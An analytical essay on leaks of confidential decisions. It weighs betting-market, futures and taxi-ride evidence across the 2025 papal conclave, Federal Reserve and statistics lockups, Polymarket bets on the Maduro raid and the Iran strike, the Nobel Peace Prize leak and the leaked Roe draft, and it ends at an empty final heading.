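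White smoke appeared at 6:07 p.m., and a cardinal read out Prevost's name from the balcony at 7:14. For those 67 minutes, outsiders knew that there was a new pope but not who he was. Most guessed Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state and one of the favourites, because the cardinals had needed only four ballots. According to the excerpt in America magazine, nearly everyone in the press room expected Parolin, and so did officials in his department. The excerpt also includes a secondhand report that the Vatican newspaper had an edition ready to print.

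The speed of the decision showed that the cardinals had quickly rallied around one man. To work out who he was, outsiders also had to know whom the cardinals had preferred at the start, and they were wrong about that.

### What flat odds can prove

Gamblers made the same mistake. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. People bet around $30 million on the next pope at one such market, Polymarket, according to the election forecaster Nate Silver, who consults for the company. In *Why didn't anyone predict the American pope*, Silver writes that Parolin and the Filipino cardinal Luis Antonio Tagle were priced at no better than roughly 30% each when the conclave began, and Prevost at between 1% and 2%. Parolin's price jumped when the white smoke appeared. CNN found Prevost at similar odds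 on a second market, Kalshi, just before the smoke.

At those odds, Prevost's election carried between 5.6 and 6.6 bits of surprise. If each of the 133 electors had been equally likely to win, it would have carried 7.1 bits, so the market's odds were barely better than chance.

The flat price is evidence against a leak of the outcome, and it is stronger evidence because the secret became valuable well before the final count. Prevost gained votes on both of the morning's ballots, and Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago later said that by lunch the direction was "probably unstoppable". The waiters noticed that the mood had lifted. For more than seven hours, from the black smoke at 11:51 until the announcement, every elector had a tip that could have multiplied a gambler's stake fifty times or more. If anyone had received that tip and bet heavily on it, the price would have risen.

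A few people won large sums. One Polymarket user made a profit of $63,683 on a bet of just over $1,000. Another bettor turned $526 into $52,641 on Kalshi, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret Conclave Exposé Reveals Who Almost Beat Leo*. Anyone who bought at those long-shot prices would have earned the same returns, and with dozens of candidates on offer, somebody was likely to hold the winner. A person who knew the result would probably have bet more, although a cautious one might have kept the bet small to avoid attention.

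So the odds show that nobody with inside knowledge moved a large amount of money, which is a narrower conclusion than that nobody outside knew. A tip could have gone to a diplomat, a bishop or a reporter who never bets, and some Catholics think it immoral to gamble on a papal election at all. How much the flat price should count depends on how many leaks would have reached the market. Suppose someone starts with a 20% suspicion that the name got out that afternoon. If half of all such leaks would have moved the price, the flat price lowers the suspicion to about 11%:

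(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

If only one leak in ten would have moved it, the suspicion falls only to about 18%.

Silver gives three reasons to lean towards the lower sensitivity: papal elections are rare, big investors have little reason to take part, and the typical trader knows little about the Church. But the brokers of sixteenth-century Rome show that betting on a conclave can thrive on leaks when leaks are plentiful.

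The mistaken journalists and officials are better evidence than the odds that the name didn't leak. They worked beside the conclave and knew many of the people in it, so a leaked name would probably have reached some of them early. But they were still confident of the wrong man after the cardinals had finished voting.

One piece of contrary evidence is a comment under Silver's article from an anonymous reader in Italy, who said that Prevost had been among the top few candidates there during the last week and that some newspapers made him the favourite after the first day's vote. Even if the commenter is right, the papers may have favoured Prevost without a leak. Cardinal Joseph Tobin of Newark had told journalists before the conclave that he thought Prevost had a good chance, according to Anabaptist World's *Inside the conclave*.

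### The vote counts

Several insider accounts of conclaves had already appeared when CNN's article on the betting quoted the economist Eric Zitzewitz as saying that conclaves produce no tell-all memoirs, even long afterwards. In 2005 the Italian journalist Lucio Brunelli used a cardinal's notes to publish a detailed account of that year's conclave in the magazine *Limes* (Catholic World Report's *Are the cardinals forever bound to not reveal the results*). Pope Francis, who had been an elector in 2005, gave his own version, including voting results, in a 2024 interview book (RealClearReligion's *Pope Francis and Conclave Secrecy* (2024)). He may not have broken any rule, since de Souza, in the same article, reads the law as letting a pope release himself or any other elector from secrecy.

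Within weeks of the 2013 conclave, Cardinal Walter Kasper said he had voted for Francis from the beginning. *Down memory lane* (Ostling, 2019) reports that in March 2019 O'Connell published the first-ballot votes for all 22 candidates, including 30 for Angelo Scola, 26 for Jorge Bergoglio (the future Francis) and 22 for Marc Ouellet.

In 2025 the delay between the vote and the leak shrank to days. On 12 May, four days after the election, the Irish Times' *Inside the conclave* (2025) reconstructed the voting. The fullest account so far is O'Connell and Piqué's *The Election of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which first appeared in Spanish in autumn 2025. O'Connell and Piqué gave Leo a copy on a flight to Turkey that November.

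O'Connell and Piqué report that more than 30 men received votes on the first ballot. Péter Erdő of Hungary, the conservatives' choice, came first, and only he, Prevost and Parolin received between 20 and 30 votes. Erdő then lost support, and Prevost won the fourth ballot with 108 votes, 19 more than he needed. *What a new book tells us about the conclave that elected Pope* (McLellan, 2026) says that O'Connell and Piqué interviewed cardinals on the record before and after the conclave, but also relied on many unnamed sources for events inside the chapel. The named cardinals mostly describe the atmosphere, but Cardinal Robert McElroy explained that each elector kept a tally in a notebook and had to hand it over at the end. If all the electors complied, the published figures come from memory.

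The final count is fairly secure. The *Wall Street Journal*, in a separate account that The Daily Beast summarises, also reported more than 100 votes for Prevost. Osoro has publicly admitted to the double ballot. The first-round count is much less certain, because the *Journal* reported more than 40 votes for Parolin, well above the range in the book. Either figure is possible with 133 votes in total. McLellan says some cardinals had expected Parolin to start with 40 to 45 votes, so a source may have passed on the forecast as the result.

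O'Connell and Piqué had also been friends with Francis for more than twenty years, and he had baptised their children. They present Leo's election as Francis's last surprise, and a weak start for Parolin fits that story. Before the conclave, Piqué had written that Francis did not want Parolin to succeed him, and her article circulated among Latin American cardinals who had believed the opposite. Cardinals who shared their sympathies may have been readier to talk to them, though this does not make the book's figure wrong. A pope could settle the question by opening the envelope in the archive.

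The same oath covered the winner's name and the vote counts, so the oath alone cannot explain why one stayed secret and the other did not. The name had to stay inside for an afternoon, during which the cardinals had no phones and could not meet outsiders. The counts have to stay secret for good, and the cardinals were free to meet reporters the next day. If each of the 133 had only a 2% chance of ever talking, and they decided independently, then:

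chance that at least one talks = 1 − 0.98¹³³ ≈ 93%

Burning the ballots does little to prevent such leaks, because the scrutineer has already read every vote aloud to the whole room. The rules do protect individual cardinals' choices well. Because ballots are anonymous and electors disguise their handwriting, each elector knows the totals and his own vote but can only guess at anyone else's. Although Kasper could reveal his own vote, no single cardinal could publish a full list of who had voted for whom.

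The Church could protect the totals in a similar way, by having the scrutineers announce only whether someone had reached two thirds. Only the three scrutineers and the three cardinals who check their work would then know the counts, instead of all 133 electors. This would slow the election, because the cardinals use the totals to find a candidate they can agree on. Cardinal Stephen Chow of Hong Kong said that the first ballot shows which candidates carry the most weight, and that the next two make things clearer. Without the totals, the cardinals might need many more days to agree, and they would have to keep the winner's name from getting out during those days too.

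## Central banks and official statistics

Market prices give a much better measure of leaks from central banks and statistical agencies than betting odds did for the conclave. The US Federal Reserve announces interest-rate decisions eight times a year, and agencies publish figures on jobs, prices and output every month, all at fixed times. Anyone who learns the news even ten minutes early can trade on it in some of the world's largest markets, where computers record every transaction to the second. If the news leaks, trades should start to shift in the direction it implies before the official release.

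### Blackouts and lockups

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the Federal Reserve's target for the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. Its decision must stay secret only until it is announced, but the record of how members reached it stays closed for longer. The Federal Reserve published the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, June 16-17, 2026* (2026) three weeks after the decision, and it publishes full transcripts years later.

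Federal Reserve officials and staff may not give the public their views on monetary policy during a communications blackout around each FOMC meeting. Under the staff rules (Federal Reserve, 2011), which the Fed reaffirmed in January 2026, the blackout starts on the second Saturday before a meeting and ends at 11:59 p.m. on the day after it. *The Curious Case of the Vanished FOMC Blackout Schedule* (Cloud Y, 2026) lists the blackout for the meeting that ends on 9 December 2026 as 28 November to 10 December. The title refers to a calendar that disappeared from the Fed's website in November, around the time the Fed announced a 2027 meeting with no vote on rates, which would leave only a discussion to leak.

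Even during a blackout, staff may talk to banks and investors to gather information, as long as they reveal nothing confidential, which can be difficult. *What Insights Do Taxi Rides Offer into Federal Reserve Leakage?* (Finer, 2018) cites Laurence Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, as saying that outsiders can learn about the Fed from the questions it asks them. Failing to respond can also reveal information. The president of the Richmond Fed resigned in 2017 over a conversation with a journalist at Medley Global Advisors, a firm that sells policy news to investors. By his account, the journalist raised confidential details, and he may have confirmed them by not saying that he couldn't discuss them.

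The Fed and several statistical agencies have also deliberately given more people early access to their releases. In a lockup, accredited reporters receive the text shortly before its release, usually in a guarded room, so they can ask questions and write accurate stories. They agree to an embargo, a promise not to publish before the set time.

### Trading during the Fed's embargo

Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016), in *Can information be locked up?*, looked for leaks before 126 Fed announcements between September 1997 and June 2013. They first used the prices of futures contracts that pay out according to the Fed's interest rate to infer the rate investors expected. They counted 25 announcements as surprises because the new target differed from the expected rate by at least 0.125 percentage points, half the Fed's smallest normal step.

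They then examined trading in E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts that follow the share prices of large US companies. This market handled about $170 billion a day in mid-2013. For each half hour, the researchers calculated:

order imbalance = (purchases − sales) ÷ (purchases + sales)

Every trade has both a buyer and a seller, so the formula counts it as a purchase or a sale depending on which of them started it. The researchers assumed that an eager buyer had started the trade if the price was higher than the last different price, and an eager seller if it was lower. Out of 1,000 trades, 542 purchases and 458 sales would give an imbalance of 8.4%.

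Someone who knew that an unexpected rate cut was coming would buy, because rate cuts tend to raise share prices. Before an unexpected increase they would sell, so the researchers reversed the sign of the imbalance in those cases, so that a positive value always meant trading in the profitable direction. They compared surprise announcements with unsurprising ones and with ordinary days, because shares tended to rise before Fed announcements whatever the news, by about 0.49% over the previous 24 hours in one earlier study. A general rise was therefore not a sign of a leak, though orders that matched the coming surprise might be.

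In the half hour before a surprise announcement, the imbalance was higher than before an unsurprising one, by 8.4 percentage points when measured in trades and 9.4 points when measured in dollars. The imbalance in this market normally averages less than 1%. The researchers found nothing unusual in the preceding half hour. News reports often appeared a few minutes ahead of schedule, so trading on published news could have looked like a leak, but the imbalance remained when the researchers used the times the reports actually appeared.

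The working paper estimated total profits of $4.5 million to $210.5 million. The low figure assumes that only the surplus orders were informed and equals about $180,000 per surprise. The high figure assumes that an informed trader took the right side of every transaction in the half hour, so it is a ceiling rather than a realistic estimate. In the abstract of the published version, Bernile and colleagues dropped the range and called the profits "arguably large".

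The evidence comes from few events. Seven of the 25 surprises came in 2005 and none after 2008. The effect appeared before the 19 surprises that were good for shares but not before the six that were bad. Only four announcements qualified under an older definition of surprise, based on how far futures prices moved after the news. Orders leaned strongly in the direction of the coming news before three of them, but four cases are too few for a reliable test.

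Bernile and colleagues also looked at lockups for jobs, inflation and GDP figures, and found no sign of informed trading. The agencies may have guarded their lockups better, but there are other explanations. These figures come out at 8:30 a.m., an hour before the US stock market opens, when futures trading is thin and a large order would attract attention. The Fed made its announcements in the early afternoon, when such trades were easier to hide. The researchers also measured surprise less accurately for the morning figures, because they had to use surveys of economists instead of up-to-date market prices.

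### Early drift in other US figures

*Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2017) covered many more releases and examined prices instead of orders. Of the 30 regular announcements it followed from January 2008 to March 2014, 20 moved share or government bond prices. For nine of those 20, prices began to drift in the direction of the news about half an hour before its release. This drift made up about 40% of the total price move on average. The researchers estimated that informed traders made $95 million in share futures and $89 million in bond futures.

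Two of the nine were early estimates of GDP, and their drift was statistically clear only in bonds. Bernile and colleagues had tested GDP releases only in share futures, so they may have missed a leak that was detectable only in bonds.

A drift of 40% does not mean that traders knew 40% of the figures in advance, because investors react most to the first news they get, even when it is unreliable. In one example that Kurov and colleagues worked out, an early signal was half as precise as the official figure and showed two thirds of the surprise, yet it moved the price as much as the official release did later.

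They also telephoned and emailed the organisations to ask how each one protected its figures. The results for the 20 market-moving announcements were:

| How reporters got the figures | Announcements | With early drift |
|---|---|---|
| No early access | 4 | 2 |
| In a locked room | 13 | 5 |
| Electronically, under embargo | 3 | 2 |

These counts are too small to prove much. In a statistical test based on the size of the drift, the drift was larger where reporters had early access, especially electronic access, and smaller where strict federal guidelines applied. The National Association of Realtors sent journalists its pending home sales figures electronically and asked them not to share the numbers. About 67% of the share-price move for that announcement came before the release, the largest proportion for any announcement studied.

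Security also failed inside locked rooms. According to 2012 testimony to Congress, one person used a phone during a Labor Department lockup, and a wire service accidentally transmitted figures early. News organisations had also installed their own computers in the room, and department staff could not tell exactly what the machines did.

The main objection to the leak explanation is that some traders may be good at forecasting. Two of the drifting announcements were business surveys by the Institute for Supply Management, which gave reporters no early access. Someone inside the institute could have leaked them, but an investor with good private data could also have predicted them. Investors can buy credit-card records, for example, or pay for helicopter surveys of industrial sites.

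Kurov and colleagues tested the forecasting explanation in two ways and found little support for it. They could predict part of the surprise in five announcements from the most accurate analysts' forecasts, but prices had drifted before only one of the five. An index of online prices helped to predict surprises in consumer price inflation, but prices hadn't drifted before that announcement either. Still, researchers can't test private data they never see. Drift was also negligible between 2003 and 2007, although lockups already existed. The researchers left the cause open, and the later increase might equally reflect more leaks, faster computers or stronger market reactions during the financial crisis.

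### Britain cuts off its officials

A change of policy in Britain came closer to an experiment. Ministers, their advisers and other officials used to receive figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) 24 hours early to prepare their comments. The number of people with early access to GDP figures grew from 10 or 11 in 2006–09 to around 50 in 2015–17, and more than 100 people reportedly saw some other figures. In 2016 the Department for Work and Pensions let an unauthorised person see new jobs statistics, who posted details to 300 people on a staff social network, according to Public Finance's *ONS scraps pre-release access for ministers* (2017). The authorities tightened the rules in March 2017. The national statistician, John Pullinger, concluded that the tighter rules hadn't worked and ended early access from 1 July, with rare exceptions.

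In *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022) compared how the pound moved against the dollar around releases before and after the change. From 2012 until June 2017, the pound drifted before the release of three of the four official figures that moved it (consumer prices, industrial production and retail sales). This drift averaged 42% of the total move. The researchers estimate that it was about 94% smaller from July 2017 to the end of 2019. The reaction at release grew by 32%, as one would expect if some traders no longer got the news in advance.

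The researchers used two surveys of purchasing managers by a private company, IHS Markit, as a comparison because officials had never received them early. The surveys showed no drift before the change, and the market reacted less to them afterwards. The growing reaction to official figures was therefore not part of a general trend. The researchers also found no significant effect on the pattern from the 2016 vote to leave the European Union.

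The drift in prices before releases nearly vanished after officials lost early access to the figures in July 2017, which is the strongest evidence that early trading came from leaks. A forecaster with satellite images could use them just as well in July as in June, but officials could no longer pass on figures they hadn't received. The change also points to officials rather than reporters as the source, because the ONS went on giving journalists early access. The journalists had to stay in a locked briefing room until the release, whereas officials had held the figures for a day without being confined.

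Officials had the figures for 24 hours, but the drift became statistically clear only about 30 minutes before the release. An informed trader has good reasons to wait until shortly before a release, because unrelated news could wipe out the profit from an earlier trade and an order is easier to hide when the market is busy. This weakens the case against reporters at the Fed's lockups, because trades that begin when the lockup begins could come from someone who had known the decision for hours.

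The British study's 94% is a rough estimate, because there were only about 30 releases of each figure after the change and the researchers had to pool them. The two private surveys showed no drift even before the change, so comparing the official figures with them can't rule out that early trading was fading for some other reason, such as officials growing more careful during the public controversy. The policy also removed nearly everyone from the list at once, so the study doesn't show what shortening it from 50 people to 10 would have done.

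The British figures don't support a simple rule that more insiders mean more leaks, although each extra insider is another person who could talk. About 50 people saw the GDP figure early by 2017, yet it was the only official market-moving release without significant drift. GDP is also the only figure for which the researchers obtained the size of the early-access list in every year from 2006 to 2017.

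Other governments have been slower to end officials' early access. According to a 2020 survey that Kurov and colleagues cite, Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United States were among the countries that still gave it to some officials. But the US Labor Department ended its lockups for reporters in May 2020. One objection to lockups was that, even without a leak, news agencies could send figures from the room to high-speed traders at the exact moment of release, while most people waited for a slower website.

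### Taxis to the New York Fed

Market data can suggest that someone knew a secret, but not who told them. Finer instead looked for meetings where information could have leaked. The New York Fed carries out the central bank's trades and deals constantly with large banks, many of which have offices a taxi ride away. In 2014, after a freedom of information request, New York City's taxi regulator released records of the time and place of each pick-up and drop-off. The study covered more than 500 million rides from 2009 to 2014, according to Chicago Booth Review.

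Finer counted rides between the blocks around the New York Fed and those around the big banks. He also looked for pairs of passengers, one from each area, who got out at the same place at about the same time and might have been meeting for lunch. Intelligence agencies call this kind of work traffic analysis, which means studying who contacts whom without seeing what they say.

Late-night rides from the banks to the New York Fed roughly doubled just after the blackout lifted. The increase, between 1 and 3 a.m., was 0.38 rides per FOMC meeting, or about 18 rides over the 48 scheduled meetings in six years. Much of it came in 2012. Finer searched many time periods, which makes chance findings likely, but the result held up after a statistical correction for this. Lunchtime pairs also rose, by slightly more than one per meeting. Some of that increase came on the day after the announcement, while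 the blackout was still in force.

The late-night passengers could not have leaked the rate decision, because the Fed had announced it a day and a half earlier. They could have discussed the arguments behind it or what the Fed might do next. But nobody knows who the passengers were, and some probably had no connection to either institution. Finer also suggested innocent explanations, including a backlog of ordinary business from the blackout.

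*When Bankers Go to Hail*, a later paper in *Management Science*, also used taxi rides to measure contact between the Fed and banks. It found that more contact tended to come before lower stock market returns, particularly around the Fed's public announcements. It interpreted this as a sign that the Fed gathers more information in person when it privately has bad news about the economy. If so, the useful information mostly flowed into the Fed, with permission, and the bankers needn't have learned anything secret.

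The meetings could still have leaked information. If Fed staff meet more bankers when they are worried, the number of visitors is a side channel, although for most of the period the taxi records came out too late for a trader to use.

### Dinners and departing staff

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that the Fed's inspector general was examining whether Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had broken the blackout. In June, hours after a policy meeting, she had attended a private Bank of America dinner in New York with executives from hedge funds and other Wall Street firms. Bowman denies discussing monetary policy there, according to Raw Story's *Trump-picked Fed official faces probe over private dinner with finance executives* (2026). The rate decision was already public, so any leak would have concerned the committee's discussion or its plans.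 A guest could have traded on that at any time in the following weeks, and a test of trading in the half hour before the next announcement could easily miss it.

Price tests are even less suited to stolen documents, because a foreign government might want them for its own planning and never trade on them. In July 2026 the inspector general found that the Fed had failed to keep critical economic information from "foreign adversaries" (Campbell, 2026, *Fed officials mishandled sensitive information*).

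Two months later, the inspector general issued a public alert about an employee who may have taken classified FOMC information on leaving and who had been involved in an earlier security incident (Derby, 2026, *Fed IG flags incident of employee who may have left Fed*). The employee had repeatedly moved files to unencrypted devices before retiring in July 2024, according to Bracken (2026), in *Fed employee repeatedly removed sensitive files, watchdog finds*. The alert came more than two years after the employee left.

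## Classified plans, court drafts and prize committees

Until recently nobody could look for leaks of military plans in market prices, because no market took bets on military operations. Prediction markets such as Polymarket now sell contracts on air strikes, invasions and the fall of presidents. A soldier who knows the date of an operation can profit by betting on it, without telling anyone.

Governments protect such plans by classifying them. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, US officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much damage its release would do. A person may see it only if an agency has granted them a clearance after a background check, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and their job requires that particular information. Because of this last requirement, called "need to know", a Top Secret clearance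 does not give access to every Top Secret file. For the most sensitive programmes, officials add compartments, each with its own list of approved people, and someone on one list may know nothing about the other compartments.

Agencies use clearances to screen out people who are likely to leak secrets, and compartments to limit how many people know each one. Signed secrecy agreements give the government grounds to punish leakers. None of these measures physically confines the planners, and most of them go home at night, like jurors in an ordinary trial.

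### Thirteen bets on a raid

On 3 January 2026, US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife in Caracas. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces master sergeant, had worked on the operation since about 8 December, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*. Prosecutors allege that he opened a Polymarket account on 26 December and began betting the next day on four outcomes by 31 January: US forces being in Venezuela, Maduro being out of power, a US invasion, and President Trump invoking war powers.

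ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) reports 13 trades between 27 December and 2 January, with a total stake of $33,934 and a profit of about $409,881. The Justice Department gives the stake as $33,034 and the date of the last bet as 26 January. That date is presumably an error, since the raid had ended three weeks earlier.

Nearly all the profit came from the contracts on Maduro's removal. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets, alleges in its own complaint that Van Dyke staked more than $32,500 on those contracts, mostly on the night of 2 January, and made more than $404,000 (Golden, Toropin and Schoenbaum, 2026, *Meet the 38-year-old special forces officer charged with using classified info*). Each winning contract pays a dollar, so he must have paid an average of about 7 cents each. That price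 implies a probability of roughly one in 13 that Maduro would be removed, which means the event carried about 3.7 bits of surprise.

Van Dyke is not charged with telling anyone about the raid, and whatever leaked did so through the trades. Polymarket records every trade on a blockchain, a public ledger that identifies traders only by account. On the night of 2 January, anyone could have seen a week-old account bet thousands of dollars on an event that most traders thought unlikely. If the allegations are true, the trades were a side channel, because the trader had every reason to hope that nobody would infer anything from them.

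The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) describes trading bots that look for signs of insider activity so that their owners can copy the bets. A foreign intelligence service could run the same software. In this case it would have learned little about where or how the Americans planned to strike, and it could not have known that the account belonged to a soldier. The raid succeeded, so any warning was too vague or too late to save Maduro. But the same bets placed a week earlier could have given Maduro's government time to act.

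Reports of unusual trading appeared soon after the raid, and on 6 January Van Dyke asked Polymarket to delete his account. Prosecutors say he falsely claimed to have lost access to his email. Polymarket says it had found someone trading on classified information and alerted the Justice Department. He was easy to trace because, according to the CFTC, he had funded the bets by moving $35,000 from his personal bank account to a cryptocurrency exchange. The law professor Joshua Mitts calls the case "the exception, not the norm" in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, noting that Van Dyke used a personal email address, whereas other traders can stay completely anonymous.

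### Keeping the agreement

Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. Jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026. ABC News describes the trial as the first for insider trading involving a prediction market. The CFTC's complaint was also its first insider-trading case over prediction-market contracts, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026).

Much of the legal argument is about whether the contracts were "swaps", a kind of financial contract covered by federal commodities law, or simply bets. The answer could decide three of the five charges. At a hearing in October, the defence called the trades gambling with no direct connection to an economic outcome, and Judge Margaret Garnett asked the defence to consider Venezuela's oil wealth. Fisher (2026) reported in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*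 that she also said "the core criminality" alleged was an official's use of confidential information. She later refused to dismiss the case. ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026) reports the defence's argument that prosecutors could not show any link between the alleged crimes and New York.

Van Dyke's lawyers have not conceded that he made the trades, and they suggest that public information could have supported them. They also say he believed he had done nothing wrong, because he never disclosed details of the operation and so kept to his nondisclosure agreements. Garnett has ruled that they may not present this argument to the jury as a defence to insider trading, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026).

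The agreements may be broader than the lawyers suggest. Van Dyke promised in them never to "divulge, publish, or reveal by writing, words, conduct, or otherwise" anything classified or sensitive about military operations. A large bet on a public ledger might count as revealing something by conduct. But a soldier would probably read that promise as a rule against talking to reporters, and an explicit ban on trading would be harder to dispute. The White House warned its staff in April 2026 not to use private information on prediction markets, after the Associated Press reported well-timed bets by new accounts on a ceasefire between the US and Iran.

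### Searching two years of bets

One prosecution says little about how often insiders trade. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, tried to measure it by screening more than 93,000 Polymarket markets and nearly 50,000 accounts, or wallets, from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pairing of a wallet with a market separately, because someone may have inside knowledge of one event and none of the next. The score combined five signals:

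- how large the bet was compared with other people's bets in the market
- how large it was compared with the same trader's usual bets
- how profitable it was
- how close to the event the trader placed it
- how consistently the trader bet in one direction

Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 pairs. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above chance. Mitts and Ofir estimated the total abnormal profit at $143 million, or about $680 per flagged pair, so few of the flagged traders can have made sums close to those in the Maduro case.

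The win rate needs careful interpretation because profit is one of the screen's five signals, so the screen favours winners. To estimate what chance would produce, Mitts and Ofir used a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data and recalculates the result. This corrects for the bias only if the test reruns the whole screen on each shuffled version. Even a perfect test could rule out only luck, and could not distinguish a soldier with secret information from a good forecaster.

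Mitts himself distinguishes informed traders from insiders. Before the 2024 US presidential election, some traders built models of the vote by state and county. Mitts calls their trades "informed" because nobody else had their forecasts, which he therefore counts as nonpublic information. But these traders were not insiders, because they worked out the forecasts themselves and no one had entrusted them with a secret. Mitts describes the method as "just a statistical screen" and says it cannot show that any particular trader got information improperly.

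For the same reason, the $143 million is not a reliable minimum for insider profits. Mitts and Ofir call it almost certainly a lower bound because they left out sales and positions below $500 and could not detect insiders who deliberately kept their bets small. Those omissions understate informed trading, but the figure also overstates insider profits by including successful forecasters, and nobody knows which error is larger.

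### The hours before the Iran strike

Six newly created wallets made a total of about $1.2 million by betting that the United States would strike Iran by 28 February 2026. They bought in the hours before the American and Israeli attack that day, at prices as low as 10 cents. One account, "Magamyman", placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. Mitts and Ofir estimate its profit at about $553,000.

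The six wallets were new and bet in the same direction at nearly the same time, which makes coincidence hard to believe. A single person could have controlled several of them, so there may not have been six leaks. Investigators would also have to rule out that the bettors relied on public clues, such as movements of aircraft and ships. Nobody has shown who owned the wallets or what the owners knew.

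A low market price may not mean that nothing has leaked. If the wallets' owners did have inside information, someone outside the planning rooms could still have bought a strike contract for 17 cents barely an hour before the news. Quartz reported that traders put more than $529 million into contracts on the timing of the strikes and the fate of Iran's supreme leader, so the wallets' winnings equalled about 0.2% of the money that changed hands. A researcher who looked only at the overall price could easily have missed these trades. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found them by examining individual wallets, which is possible on a public ledger but not in the anonymous futures data that economists used to study the Federal Reserve.

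The Anti-Corruption Data Collective looked for a broader pattern in all 435,672 Polymarket markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It defined a longshot bet as a wallet buying at least $2,500 of contracts within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Of the 66,425 longshot bets, 14% won overall, compared with 25% in political markets and 52% in military and defence markets. In the last 12 hours before military markets closed, more longshot bets won than lost.

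Each of those bets cost 35 cents or less, so if the prices had been fair, at most 35% should have won on average. Insider trading is one possible explanation for the excess of at least 17 percentage points. But many bets concern the same few events, and a single surprise attack can turn hundreds of them into winners at once, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent bets would. Excess wins can also occur without insiders. The Collective gives the example of the 2024 election, when the market underestimated Trump. Late bets can also win because traders see early reports of an attack before the market has reacted.

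The Collective expects the most insider risk where a group decides on behalf of an institution, as in an army, a government or a central bank. A military strike needs planners, pilots and support staff, who all learn something before the public does. By contrast, few people are involved in choosing a politician's words for a speech, and no one knows an election result in advance. The contracts have also become more precise. In a sample of 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, "yes" cost 10 cents on average when the attack had to come on a particular day and 43 cents when traders had more than a week. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet made a profit of $9,000 in the first case and $1,325 in the second. These markets therefore pay most for knowing the date, which is often the most closely guarded part of a military plan.

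### A prize decided by five people

The Norwegian Nobel Committee, which awards the Peace Prize, is tiny by comparison, with five members and a small staff. It has to keep the winner's name secret for a few days in early October, and it keeps the nomination records closed for 50 years.

The name of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize winner apparently leaked before the announcement. In the early hours of 10 October, the price of a Polymarket contract on the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado rose from under 4 cents to more than 70. The committee announced her as the winner later that morning. If the prices are read as probabilities, her win carried about 4.6 bits of surprise at 4 cents and about 0.5 bits at 70. Anyone watching the market overnight could therefore have learned about nine tenths of that information without knowing who was buying.

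The Nobel Institute, the committee's administrative body, investigated. Its director, Kristian Berg Harpviken, had first suspected espionage, and in early 2026 he said that a digital intrusion remained the most likely explanation. The inquiry did not establish who had obtained the name or how, so it remains possible that an insider talked. The buyers could in principle have guessed well and been copied by other traders, but a leak is much more likely, because the price jumped from an outsider's to a favourite's in a few hours with no public news.

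The odds on the new pope barely moved while 133 cardinals were choosing him, yet the odds on the Peace Prize jumped although only a few people knew the winner. The cardinals had no phones and could not leave, whereas the Nobel staff worked in an ordinary office with networked computers. If Harpviken is right about the intrusion, replacing the committee members with more trustworthy people would not have prevented the leak. Keeping the winner's name off networked computers might have prevented it, and so might choosing the winner on the morning of the announcement. The second would be awkward, because the staff need time to write the citation and prepare for the press.

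### The Supreme Court's lost draft

On 2 May 2022 Politico published a draft US Supreme Court majority opinion overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had established a constitutional right to abortion. Justice Samuel Alito had circulated the draft inside the Court in February. The Court issued its decision on 24 June, and the final opinion closely followed the draft. The leak revealed the outcome nearly eight weeks early. It also exposed part of the Court's working record, because it made public a draft, which the public rarely sees.

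Chief Justice John Roberts confirmed that the document was genuine and ordered the Court's Marshal, Gail Curley, to find the source. Curley's report, which the Court released in January 2023, found that 82 employees had had access to the draft, besides the nine justices. Investigators interviewed 97 employees, all of whom denied leaking it, and had them sign sworn statements. They examined Court laptops and phones and looked at printing records, many of which were incomplete. They thought it unlikely that an outsider had broken into the Court's computers, but could not rule out that someone had carelessly left a copy in a public place. They could not establish that any particular person was more likely than not the source.

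Curley later said that she had also spoken with the justices but had not asked them to sign sworn statements. She said nothing she learned had implicated them or their spouses. Critics objected that she had treated the nine justices more gently than the other 82 people with access.

The inquiry did find some leaks that nobody had been looking for. Several employees admitted telling their spouses about the draft or the justices' votes. These conversations would presumably have stayed unknown if Politico had published nothing.

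To pick one person out of 91 equally likely suspects, an investigator needs log₂(91), or about 6.5 bits of information. The published text provided almost none, because everyone had received essentially the same document. The Court could have made the leak easier to trace by giving each reader a slightly different copy, which intelligence agencies call a canary trap. Seven small choices of wording, each with two versions, allow 128 distinct copies, enough for all 91 suspects. This might have deterred a leaker who planned to hand over the document itself, but a determined one could have evaded it by paraphrasing the draft or comparing two copies.

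Curley's report recommended limiting who could handle drafts, tightening the rules on removing documents from the building and keeping better records of printing. The *New York Times* has since reported that Roberts had employees sign nondisclosure agreements in late 2024. An agreement might deter someone who is deciding whether to talk, but it does not prevent accidents. In June 2024 the Court briefly posted an unannounced opinion about emergency abortions on its website, where Bloomberg found it. The Court said its publications unit had uploaded the document by mistake.

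### The arithmetic of talkative insiders

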